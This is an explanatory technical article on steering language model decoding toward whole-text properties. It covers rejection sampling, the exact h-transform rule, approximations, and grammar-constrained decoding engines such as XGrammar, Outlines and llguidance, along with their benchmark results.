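# Steering token-by-token language model generation toward properties of the whole text

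## How does a language model write, and what is a property of the whole text?

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to produce text that meets a requirement its training did not build in. For example, the output may have to be well-formed data that a program can read, or an English translation may have to sound formal as well as be accurate. One can retrain the model for each requirement, but another family of methods takes less computation. These methods leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the probabilities of the next word as the model writes. However, the requirement applies to the finished text, most of which has not been written when these methods act.

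### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which may be characters, pieces of words or whole words. The designers choose which to use, and most current models mix the three. For example, a model may build "tokenization" from "token", "i", "zat" and "ion" (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). The designers fix the vocabulary, the set of available tokens, before training. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model family from Meta, has 128,256 tokens (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*).

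Given a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum turns them into next-token probabilities, which add up to one. One entry in the vocabulary is a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole text then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities met along the way:

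P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ, end) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × P(end | w₁ … wₙ)

If the user supplies a prompt, every factor is also conditional on the prompt. A model that outputs only next-token probabilities therefore defines a distribution over all finished texts, provided that it eventually stops with probability one, which a cap on length guarantees.

For example, suppose a model answers a request in exactly two tokens. The first token is "Sure" with probability 0.6 or "Certainly" with probability 0.4. After "Sure", the second token is "thing" or "sir", each with probability 0.5. After "Certainly", it is "sir" with probability 0.9 or "mate" with probability 0.1. The whole reply "Sure thing" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, "Sure sir" also has 0.30, "Certainly sir" has 0.36 and "Certainly mate" has 0.04.

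There are several ways to turn these probabilities into text. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability and appends it to the prefix, which is mathematically the same as drawing a whole text from the distribution over whole texts, as Welleck and colleagues point out. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. In the toy case, it starts with "Sure" and produces a reply with probability 0.30, although "Certainly sir" is more likely. Beam search extends several prefixes at once and keeps the most likely few, so a beam of two would find "Certainly sir".

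Greedy decoding and beam search both aim for the single most likely text, which is often poor. The same survey reports that exact search for the most likely translation frequently returns an empty string. Sampling sometimes draws a very unlikely token, and the text becomes incoherent, so practitioners adjust the sampling. A temperature setting divides the scores by a constant before the exponentiation. Values near zero approach greedy decoding, and a value of one changes nothing. Other settings cut off the least likely tokens. All of these adjustments act on one next-token distribution at a time, and none of them imposes a requirement on the finished text.

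### Conditions on the finished text

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) lists lexical, semantic and grammatical constraints, as well as any function that evaluates "some global property over the entire sequence". A global property here is a yes/no test or numerical score of a finished text.

Being valid JSON is the clearest example of a property of the whole text. JSON is a notation that programs use to exchange data. It consists of nested brackets, quoted names and values, and a parser either accepts a text as JSON or rejects it. One can also add further requirements. In one of Parys and colleagues' benchmarks, a valid file needed at least three name–value pairs, and the first pair was prescribed.

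Whether a line rhymes and has ten syllables is also a yes/no question, though a less clear-cut one. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, gave GPT2-Medium, a small language model by today's standards, the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked all three requirements. Without steering, the model never succeeded. Shakespeare's own second lines passed only 45 per cent of the time, which Yang and Klein attribute to the checker being too narrow. In practice the property is whatever the test computes, so a method that steers perfectly toward the test inherits the test's errors.

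No one has a rule for deciding whether a text is formal. The usual substitute is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, which estimates the probability that a text is formal. One can use that probability as a graded score or apply a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer.

The examples also differ in how early a failure can be detected. Parys and colleagues use a small grammar for sums of zeros and ones, which admits "1+0+1". Once a text begins "0++", no continuation can make it valid, and a parser can detect this at the third character. They call a constraint prefix-checkable if, for any prefix, one can tell whether at least one valid text begins with it. JSON is prefix-checkable. Yang and Klein put metre and rhyme in the same class at the level of words, because a writer can satisfy them by never choosing a word that immediately breaks them. Topic and formality fall outside this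 class because no single word determines them. For example, a slangy first sentence may turn out to be a quotation in a formal letter.

A prefix-checkable requirement may still give no early sign that a text will violate it. If a particular token must stand at position 20, a checker can catch a violation as soon as it happens, but the first nineteen tokens provide no evidence either way. Rhyme is similar, since all the evidence arrives with the last word. Parys and colleagues argue that most real constraints on language models are prefix-checkable and informative early on. That is plausible for the grammars and type systems they have in mind, but it leaves open how many of the properties people want from a text are like this.

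### The target distribution

Passing the test cannot be the only aim. A program that printed the same valid JSON file every time would pass, and so would a translator that produced impeccably formal English unrelated to the Spanish original. What one wants is the base model's own writing, minus the texts that fail. The target distribution states this exactly. Write Z for the total probability that the base model gives to all texts with the property. Then

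Target(w) = P(w) / Z if w has the property, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in the toy case the reply must contain "sir". Two replies qualify, and Z = 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66.

| Reply | Base model | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sure sir | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Certainly sir | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Certainly mate | 0.04 | 0 |

The two surviving replies keep their old ratio of 30 to 36. For a graded score, we replace the yes/no cut with a weight c(w), multiply P(w) by it, and rescale as before. Welleck and colleagues give the common choices for c(w). One is a classifier's probability, which can be raised to a power to strengthen its effect. Another is exp(r(w)/β), where r is a reward, such as a model's estimate of how much people would like the text. A large β leaves the base model nearly unchanged, while a small β concentrates probability on the texts with the highest reward.

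There is a deeper reason for this choice of target. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) starts from the demand that a steered model meet the constraint while departing as little as possible from the base model. It measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over texts from the new distribution, of the logarithm of new probability over old. For a yes/no property the solution is the formula above, and the proof takes two lines. On valid texts P(w) = Z × Target(w). Hence, for any distribution q that produces only valid texts,

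KL(q ‖ P) = KL(q ‖ Target) − log Z.

The last term does not depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the target distribution. Even a perfect method must therefore move −log Z away from the base model. This distance is 0.6 bits in the toy case and about 8 bits for a property that one text in 250 has.

The same framework also covers requirements on a collection of texts. *disco* (2023), a software toolkit built on the framework, gives the example of a model that writes only about sports and mentions a female character in half of its texts. No single text can satisfy or violate the second condition, so it is not a global property in the sense used here.

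### Writing everything and discarding the failures

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target distribution. It lets the base model write a whole text, keeps the text if it passes the test, and otherwise discards it and starts again. Each attempt yields a particular valid text w with probability P(w), so w appears among the kept texts with frequency P(w)/Z. If the property is a score between 0 and 1, the method keeps each text with probability equal to its score. It requires no grammar, training or knowledge of Z, and it works as well for tone as for brackets.

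Rejection sampling takes 1/Z attempts on average, with no upper limit. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model, for files to use in fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to expose bugs. The files were meant to test the database engine SQLite, and each had to fit a grammar. Only 2 of 500 samples did, or 0.4 per cent. So few successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly one in 2,000 to one in 70, but at the observed rate a set of 100 files would take 25,000 attempts. For this reason, they left rejection sampling out of their comparison and built a Markov chain sampler instead.

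The grammar required the header of every file to include a line setting a timeout of 60,000, but the prompt did not mention it, so the 0.4 per cent does not measure how badly the model writes test files. The researchers left the requirement out so that they could use one general prompt while changing the grammar from test to test. In a later experiment with a similar requirement, and again no relevant examples in the prompt, Parys and colleagues drew 2,000 samples and accepted none.

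Rejection takes few attempts when the prompt already leads the model toward the property. When the same Llama model translated questions into database queries, Parys and colleagues needed about two attempts per syntactically valid query. For molecules of a prescribed chemical class, written as strings, they needed about 793 attempts to collect 100 different ones. So Z depends on the combination of model, prompt and property, and none of the three alone predicts how many attempts are needed.

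Length also matters, because a small risk of error at each token compounds over the text. On a program-writing task, Parys and colleagues found that the model typically put 2 to 8 per cent of its probability on tokens that would break the grammar at a given position. If the risk is 2 per cent at every position and the positions are independent, the probability of generating 100 tokens without breaking the grammar is 0.13, and for 300 tokens it is 0.002.

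If a property is prefix-checkable, we can abandon an attempt as soon as no continuation of the prefix could satisfy it. The result is still exact, provided that the next attempt starts from scratch. This avoids generating the rest of each failed text, but the number of attempts stays the same. It doesn't help with tone, which can only be judged once the text is complete.

Intervening earlier, at the level of the single token, is therefore attractive but also difficult. Yang and Klein print a couplet of Shakespeare's whose first line ends in "see" and whose second runs "So long lives this and this gives life to thee". Suppose a model has written the second line as far as "life", the eighth syllable, and then adds "an". The metre is intact and the line has room for one more syllable, so a check of metre and rhyme finds no error. But the natural continuation, "end", does not rhyme with "see",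 and hardly any English word of one syllable both rhymes with "see" and can follow "an". A method that steers token by token has to reject "an" at the ninth syllable because of a problem that appears only at the tenth. An exact rule for such decisions exists, and it depends on how likely the base model is to finish the line properly from each possible next word.

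## What would perfect steering do at each token?

Let h(prefix), the future-success probability, be the chance that the base model, continuing freely from that prefix, produces a text with the property. Before the first token, h equals Z, and once the text is finished, h is 1 or 0. When the couplet line has reached "life", adding "an" brings h close to zero, whereas adding "to" leaves "thee" and several other rhymes possible. An exact steering method needs these probabilities and no other information about the future.

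### The exact rule

Call it a success if the finished text has the property. To write as the target distribution would, a method must draw each token v with the probability that v comes next, given the prefix and given success. Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that concern the base model alone:

P(v | prefix, success) = P(v | prefix) × P(success | prefix + v) / P(success | prefix)

Both success probabilities are values of h, so

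Target(v | prefix) = P(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

Perfect steering raises a token's probability if adding the token makes the finished text more likely to have the desired property, and lowers it if adding the token makes this less likely. The derivation does not depend on the kind of property. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove the rule for grammars in *Attention Meets Reachability*, and Yang and Klein start from the same factorisation for topic and formality.

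The denominator is the same for every candidate token. It is the average of h(prefix + v) over the base model's next-token probabilities, so one can multiply each candidate's probability by its h and rescale. Here is a single step with invented numbers:

| Next token | Base probability | h after this token | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
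| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The products add up to 0.35, which is h(prefix), and dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. Token A goes from the most likely token to the least likely, but its probability stays above zero because one in ten of the texts that follow it would have the desired property, and those texts belong to the target distribution.

Only the ratios between the values of h matter. If all three were a hundred times smaller, the steered probabilities would be the same. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that an estimate of h that is equal for all candidates therefore has no effect, even if its overall level is accurate. Likewise, if success is very unlikely but equally unlikely after every token, the exact rule leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged at that step.

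To see that these local choices produce the right distribution over whole texts, multiply the rule along a text w = w₁ … wₙ, including the end marker:

P(w) × [h(w₁) / h(start)] × [h(w₁w₂) / h(w₁)] × … × [h(w, end) / h(w₁ … wₙ)]

In the product, every intermediate value of h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, leaving P(w) × h(w, end) / h(start). Here h(w, end) is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails, and h(start) is Z. The product is therefore P(w)/Z for a text that passes and 0 for one that fails, exactly as the target distribution requires.

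The toy case where replies must contain "sir" confirms this. The chance of success is 0.5 after "Sure" and 0.9 after "Certainly", and Z is 0.66. The steered probability of "Sure" is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.66 = 0.45, and that of "Certainly" is 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.66 = 0.55. In both cases the second token is then certain to be "sir", so the two replies have the same probabilities as under rejection sampling.

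*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-to-one correspondence between distributions over whole texts and the sets of next-token probabilities that generate them. A model that writes from left to right can therefore, in principle, satisfy a condition on the whole text, but the right probabilities are hard to calculate.

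h refers to the base model continuing freely, even though the steered model will go on being steered. The steered model's own chance of success could not help to choose between tokens, because under exact steering it would be 1 from every prefix that the method reaches. The base model's chance measures how much of the target distribution lies in the continuations of each token.

Knowing h also saves much of the computation that rejection sampling needs. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use a simple case in which a model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and a text is valid if it contains no c. With k positions left and no c so far, h is (2/3)ᵏ. For texts of 100 letters, rejection sampling would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts per valid text. The exact rule gives a and b probability one half each at every step. Redrawing whenever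 c comes up implements this rule and takes 150 draws on average for the whole text.

### From yes/no properties to rewards

For a graded score, the value function V(prefix) takes the place of h. It is the expected weight c(w) of the finished text when the base model continues freely from the prefix. The rule and the cancellation go through unchanged:

Target(v | prefix) = P(v | prefix) × V(prefix + v) / V(prefix)

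A yes/no property is the special case in which every weight is 1 or 0.

The reward weight exp(r(w)/β) has a justification of its own. Suppose we look for the distribution q over texts that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the base model. For any q,

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ P) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ Target)

where Z is now the average of exp(r(w)/β) over the base model's texts. As with yes/no properties, only the last term depends on q, so the best q is the target distribution. The identity also shows that the shortfall of any other q is exactly β times its divergence from the target. Sampling accurately and doing well on the penalised reward are the same aim.

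This links steering to how developers train language models to be helpful. As Blondel and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning commonly maximises this same penalised reward by adjusting the model's weights until its next-token probabilities approximate the target. In the ideal case, a model trained this way and an untouched base model steered by the exact V would generate text from the same distribution. Training is done once for a fixed reward, whereas steering can use a different reward for each request but needs V at every token.

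V can differ between two tokens even when their continuations have the same average reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every continuation of the first token earns a reward of 0.5, while half the continuations of the second earn 1 and half earn 0. The average reward is 0.5 in both cases. With β = 1, V is 1.65 after the first token and 1.86 after the second, so the exact rule slightly favours the second. With β = 0.1, the values are about 148 and 11,014, and the exact rule favours the second token by a factor of 74, because a small β lets the highest-reward continuations dominate the average that defines V. A guide that predicts average reward would treat the two tokens as equal.

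The same quantity has many names. Probabilists call the rule a Doob h-transform, after the mathematician Joseph Doob. It reweights each step of a random process by a function h so that the process behaves as if a future event were certain. Alpay and Senturk call h the survival probability, Nie and colleagues call it future validity, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues call it "expected future grammaticality", a term from Park and colleagues (2024). For graded scores, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) call it the optimal twist function in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. "Value function" comes from reinforcement learning, where it often means the result of acting as well as possible from the current step on. Rohatgi and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings, since V describes what the base model would do without steering.

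### Why h cannot usually be computed

h(prefix) is the sum of the base model's probabilities for all continuations that lead to success. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) gives the example of a text that must end with "so the answer is". Finding h requires going through every possible text that ends this way. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² continuations of twenty tokens. An earlier paper from the same group, *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang et al., 2023), notes that exact conditioning is often intractable for a requirement as simple as one keyword at the end of a sentence.

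Since h(prefix) is the average of h(prefix + v) over the next token v, it can be computed by working backward from finished texts, where h is known. Zhao and colleagues write the optimal twist this way, and Blondel and colleagues show that the corresponding recursion for rewards is the soft Bellman equation, a standard equation of reinforcement learning. Working backward saves effort when many prefixes have the same future and can share a table entry. But in a large language model, the next-token probabilities may depend on every earlier token, so each prefix needs its own entry and the table is as large as the sum.

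A simpler language model would not always make h easy to compute. Nie and colleagues prove that computing h exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, even when the model draws each token independently of the others. Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as JSON and program code. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and no one knows an efficient algorithm for such problems.

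If there are few enough valid texts to list, h(prefix) can be computed exactly. It is the total probability of the listed texts that begin with the prefix, divided by the probability of the prefix. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON languages of up to 2,000 valid strings, using Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The exact rule reproduced the target distribution to numerical precision. This confirms the algebra on a real model, but few practical requests have so few valid answers.

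One could also estimate h by letting the base model finish the text many times and counting the successes, but this takes many samples when success is rare. For balanced brackets of length 16, nested at most three deep, Nie and colleagues put Qwen3-8B's chance of success from the start at about one in ten million. At the first token, it would take millions of continuations to get a single success, and the sampling would have to be repeated for each candidate token.

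### What the methods put in its place

Every practical method replaces h with something cheaper. The substitutes fall into four groups:

| Substitute | What stands in for h(prefix + v) | What one needs first | Does every finished text pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reachability test | 1 if some valid text begins this way, otherwise 0 | A grammar or other prefix-checkable rule | Yes |
| Trained classifier or value function | A network's prediction | Training texts for each property | No |
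| Small tractable model | The exact chance of success under a simpler language model | Samples from the base model, once | Yes, if a finite automaton can check the property |
| Samples | Counts or comparisons of texts that the base model has written | Only a test or score | Depends on the method |

Grammar-constrained decoding uses the reachability test, keeping every token that can still lead to a valid text and treating all of them as equally promising. Alpay and Senturk, and separately Nie and colleagues, prove that this matches the exact rule only if h is the same after each of those tokens. Zhang, Kung and colleagues show how ignoring differences in h can harm a sentence that has to end with "in the park". A masking tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while their method produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

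One refinement that takes little compute is to look one token further ahead. For each candidate v, Nie and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar would allow after v. They use the probabilities at the current position, so they don't have to run the language model again. On the bracket task, this removed 14 per cent of the distance between masking and the target distribution, while exact values removed 97 per cent. On some small JSON formats, the refinement increased the distance, because a single token there can change the probabilities of everything that follows.

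The second group learns to predict the outcome. Yang and Klein train their future discriminator on prefixes, labelling each with whether the complete text had the property. For graded scores, Rohatgi and colleagues describe the usual method as having the base model finish many texts, then training a regression model to predict a finished text's weight from its prefix by minimising squared error. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average weight over the base model's completions of the prefix, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the fit would converge to V. In practice some error remains, and it can build up over a long text.

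A learned predictor can use a parser's summary of the text. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) trains a predictor on 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar to estimate future validity, with the internal state of the grammar's parser as an input. This state summarises the parts of the prefix that matter to the grammar, which makes the problem small. However, it leaves out wording that is irrelevant to the grammar but may affect what the base model writes next. The state also changes only when the parser has read a complete symbol. In one of the paper's examples, the model has written the first letters of an operator's name and only three operators remain possible, but the parser's state is still the same as before those letters.

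One can also approximate the language model and compute h exactly for the approximation, rather than approximating h directly. Zhang, Dang and colleagues train a small hidden Markov model on samples from the base model. It has a fixed number of hidden states, and each token and the next state depend only on the current state. Different prefixes can therefore share futures, which makes the backward calculation feasible. At each step, the method multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the hidden Markov model's probability that the text will then meet the requirement. The fluency comes from the base model, so the hidden Markov model only has to make this forecast.

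Zhang, Kung and colleagues extended this method to any requirement that can be checked by a finite automaton, which reads text from left to right and has a fixed number of states. Their system, Ctrl-G, fills a table with one entry for each combination of position, hidden state and automaton state. The computation grows linearly with the length of the text and the number of transitions in the automaton, and quadratically with the number of hidden states. A token that rules out every valid ending gets a probability of zero, so the requirement always holds. On a benchmark where each sentence must contain three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G included all of them every time, whereas Yang and Klein's classifier method did so 47 per cent of the time. The same hidden Markov model works for new requirements without retraining.

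It is less clear how good the forecasts are. A hidden Markov model is a crude imitation of a modern language model, and Zhang, Kung and colleagues ask whether the approximation still holds for models a hundred times larger than those in the earlier work. They applied Ctrl-G to a seven-billion-parameter model that inserted passages into stories under requirements on phrases and length. Human judges were satisfied with its output over 30 per cent more often than with GPT-4's. This is good evidence that the text is usable, but it does not measure how close the output came to the target distribution.

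The approximation also needs a base model that has not already been trained to meet the requirement. If the developers have trained it to use keywords listed in the prompt, its chance of success differs from that of a small model without such training. In this case, Zhang, Dang and colleagues replaced the Bayesian product with a weighted combination of the two models' predictions and tuned the weight by experiment.

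Methods in the last group rely on texts generated by the base model. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts like a mask and lowers its estimate of h each time a sample reveals a dead end. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the estimates can take thousands of samples to start converging. Sequential Monte Carlo extends a population of partial texts together, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. Zhao and colleagues use a learned approximation of V to decide which are promising, so their method also belongs to the second group. Its final weights use the true scores of the finished texts, so a large enough population can correct for a poor approximation.

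The Markov chain sampler of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues doesn't use h. It starts from a complete valid text and rewrites the end of it under a mask. It then accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the two texts' probabilities under the base model, with a correction for how likely masked generation was to propose each. The unknown Z appears in both target probabilities, so it cancels from their ratio. However, the model has to generate many candidate endings for each text the user receives.

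## How does grammar-constrained decoding guarantee valid output?

A program that fills in a booking form from a model's answer fails if it cannot parse the answer. Developers of such programs mostly rely on the 0/1 reachability test, and *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls masking the dominant technology for structured output. The developer first describes the format. A regular expression suffices for text without unlimited nesting, such as a date. A JSON schema lists the fields a JSON file must have and the type of each value. For program code, the developer can supply a context-free grammar. A grammar engine running alongside the language model then turns this description into masks.

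### From a format to a mask

The engine compiles the format into an automaton that reads single characters, and then repeats four steps until the text ends:

1. Look up the automaton's state after the current prefix.
2. Run the characters of each token in the vocabulary through the automaton from that state, and keep the tokens after which a valid text is still possible.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest.
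4. Sample a token, append it to the prefix and update the state.

An automaton with ten states can recognize the format `{"x": integer}`, written without spaces, where an integer is an optional minus sign followed by 0 or by a number that does not begin with 0. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram of this automaton.

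| State | Text so far | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | `{` |
| 1 | `{` | `"` |
| 2 | `{"` | `x` |
| 3 | `{"x` | `"` |
| 4 | `{"x"` | `:` |
| 5 | `{"x":` | `-` or any digit |
| 6 | `{"x":-` | any digit |
| 7 | the number 0 | `}` |
| 8 | a number that begins with 1 to 9 | any digit or `}` |
| 9 | the closing brace | the end marker |

At the start, the model may put most of its probability on "Sure" or "Here". Neither can begin a valid text, so the mask removes them and leaves tokens such as `{` and `{"`. Suppose the model draws `{"`. The automaton passes through state 1 and stops in state 2. From there, `x` leads to state 3, and the two-character token `":` leads to state 5. The model can now draw a minus sign or any token made of digits, except those with an extra leading zero, such as `07`. If it draws `42`, the automaton ends in state 8.

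If the model next gives a probability of 0.6 to `}`, 0.3 to a decimal point and 0.1 to `0`, the mask removes the decimal point because no integer contains one. Rescaling then raises `}` to 0.86 and `0` to 0.14. After the model draws `}`, the mask allows only the end marker.

Unlimited nesting needs more memory than a fixed set of states provides. After `[[[`, the automaton has to record that three brackets are open, and a text can always open more brackets than a fixed set of states can count. A pushdown automaton therefore has a stack. It adds an entry when a structure opens and removes that entry when the structure closes. Alpay and Senturk compile grammars into pushdown automata. When one rule refers to another, for example because an array contains an object, the automaton stores its place in the first rule so that it can return there. The four steps stay the same, except that the engine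 tracks a stack as well as a state.

The guarantee follows by induction. The empty prefix can grow into a valid text, and each step allows only tokens that keep this true of the text so far. The mask allows the end marker only when the text is already complete, so if generation ends normally, with that marker, the text is valid. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) adds that the model can't run out of permitted tokens, because vocabularies include all common single characters, and so the next character of some valid text is always available as a token.

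An ordinary parser can't supply the test in step 2, because it checks only whether a finished text is valid. It rejects both `{"x":4` and `{"x":y`, although a closing brace would complete the first and no continuation can make the second valid. The guarantee applies only to texts that reach the end marker, and only to the format as the engine has compiled it. It does not make 42 the right answer or preserve the relative frequencies of the valid texts.

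### Tokens that do not fit the grammar

Grammars describe text in symbols such as a quoted string, a colon or a brace. A simple engine might keep only tokens that fit within the next symbol. It would then remove the token `":`, which ends a string and adds a colon, so the model would have to write the two characters separately. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, the paper on the DOMINO decoding system, calls these "bridge tokens" and shows that removing them forces the model to use tokens it would otherwise hardly ever choose. The output is still valid, so a validity check cannot reveal the problem. The four steps above avoid it by running each token's characters through the automaton, even if they belong to several grammar symbols, but this takes more computation.

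The same string can also be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, `{"x"` can be `{"`, `x` and `"`, or four tokens of one character each. A tokeniser splits the training text in a standard way, so the model has seen some of these sequences often and others hardly at all. The mask allows all of them, since they spell the same valid text.

This becomes a practical problem when the engine writes text itself. In states 0 to 4 of the example, only one character can follow, so an engine can insert `{"x":` without running the model. Guidance, a framework from Microsoft, does this. In Geng and colleagues' tests, it took 6 to 9.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without a mask. But the engine then has to decide which tokens to insert. According to a comment in the *backend guidance* module of vLLM, an open-source server for language models, inserting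 tokens only works with tokenisers that the developers class as "canonical", whereas inserting raw bytes always works. The developers had put off implementing both methods.

A similar mismatch can occur where the prompt ends and the answer begins, because the natural token may span the boundary. Guidance handles this with "token healing", which removes the last token of the prompt and has the model choose again among tokens that begin with the same characters.

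### Computing the mask in time

The second step covers the whole vocabulary, which may exceed 100,000 tokens, and the engine has to finish it before the model is ready to sample. Outlines, one of the older open-source engines, does this work in advance by converting a JSON schema into a regular expression and computing the permitted tokens for every state. During generation, it only has to look them up. Geng and colleagues measured a median preparation time of 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema, depending on the collection of schemas. This delay is acceptable when thousands of requests share a schema, but not when every request has its own.

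A complete table of valid tokens is impossible with a stack, because the stack can hold unlimited combinations of entries. *XGrammar* (2024) uses the fact that most tokens can be checked against the top of the stack alone. Inside an array, for example, the token `]` may follow any complete element. The token `]}` also closes whatever surrounds the array, so its validity depends on entries further down. XGrammar stores the results for tokens like `]` in advance and checks the few like `]}` against the whole stack at each step.

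llguidance, an engine from Microsoft Research, computes each mask when the model needs it. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree of shared beginnings, so that if no valid text continues with "q", it can discard every token that starts with "q" at once. A fast component, the lexer, first groups characters into symbols. According to Guidance, the full parser then takes part in only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the token checks, and the engine starts in 2 milliseconds on average. The documentation of llguidance 1.7.5 gives a cost of about 50 microseconds per token for a vocabulary of 128,000.

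The automaton can also become too large. A deterministic automaton is in exactly one state at any time, while a nondeterministic one can be in several and accepts a text if any of them ends up as an accepting state. Dang and colleagues describe a function with optional arguments x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a caller must supply at least one matching pair. After the x arguments, a deterministic automaton needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ combinations that could have appeared, or about a million for twenty pairs. A nondeterministic automaton can instead follow a separate path for each pair. Its size grew linearly with n, whereas the smallest deterministic automaton grew exponentially.

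They had the same problem with SQL, a database query language. Their nondeterministic automaton had 7,999 states when it read characters, and the deterministic one had 57,263. When they rewrote the automata to read tokens, the nondeterministic one had 31,858 states, and construction of the deterministic one ran out of memory.

How someone writes a grammar can also affect how much computation decoding takes. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same format always produce the same masks, since a mask depends only on which texts are valid. They also compare two grammars that allow any string of the letters a and b. One adds a letter at a time. The other joins two shorter strings, so it can build a long string in very many ways. An engine that records all of them has to add t(t − 1)/2 entries at the t-th letter, or almost 500,000 at the thousandth, although the mask never removes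 anything. The bound applies to engines that preserve every way of parsing the text, so an engine that keeps only what the mask requires can add fewer entries.

The typical workload has changed since these engines appeared. An agent (a model that calls outside programs) may have dozens or hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and the selection differs between requests. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated requests with 100 tools each, drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. The engine could never reuse a whole grammar from an earlier request, but about 80 per cent of the parts had appeared in earlier requests.

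The rebuilt XGrammar stores masks for parts of grammars and computes most masks only when the model first reaches a state. It also replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, which handles ambiguous grammars better. On a set of function calls, preparation time fell from more than a second to about 10 milliseconds. The engine doesn't constrain the ordinary prose an agent writes between calls. When a tag opens a call, the engine applies that tool's schema.

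Computing masks on demand moves some of the work from preparation into generation. On the schemas from JSONSchemaBench, it cut preparation time from 4,960 to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask from 46 to 722 microseconds. Reusing parts lowered the time per mask to 334 microseconds. A schema that allows up to 1,000 list items would ordinarily need a separate state for each count. Handling repetition more compactly avoids this, and it then reduced preparation time to 5 milliseconds and the time per mask to 126 microseconds.

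In the final system, generation took at most 6 per cent longer than without a mask. The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang have both adopted it. Li and colleagues report that llguidance needed about 250 microseconds per token for one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 for another, well above the 50 given in its documentation. Each set of timings comes from developers of an engine, who chose the grammars they tested, so neither is a neutral measure of speed.

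### How often the engines deliver

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 JSON schemas from public code repositories, company interfaces and function-calling data. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted, and how many of those it produced valid output for. The open-source engines ran with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and had limits of 40 seconds for preparation and 40 for generation. OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models, so their rates can't be compared directly with the others. The table gives the results for function calls and for a hard set of schemas with 100 to 500 fields, as percentages of all schemas in the set.

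| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | not reported |

Without masks, even this small model was right nine times out of ten on simple function calls. Masks helped far more on the hard schemas, but every open-source engine accepted many schemas and then failed to produce valid output for them.

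This is consistent with the proof. Most of Outlines' failures were timeouts, since it could take between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process features such as a minimum number of list items. Other failures occur because an engine silently ignores a part of JSON Schema it hasn't implemented, and so enforces a looser format than the developer asked for.

The official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features and supplies valid and invalid examples for each schema, shows how common this is. XGrammar let at least one invalid example through in 38 categories but failed to compile a schema in only three. Guidance let an invalid example through in one category and had compilation failures in 25. When an engine reports that it can't handle a schema, the developer can simplify the schema or check the output separately, but the developer gets no warning when an engine ignores a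 rule.

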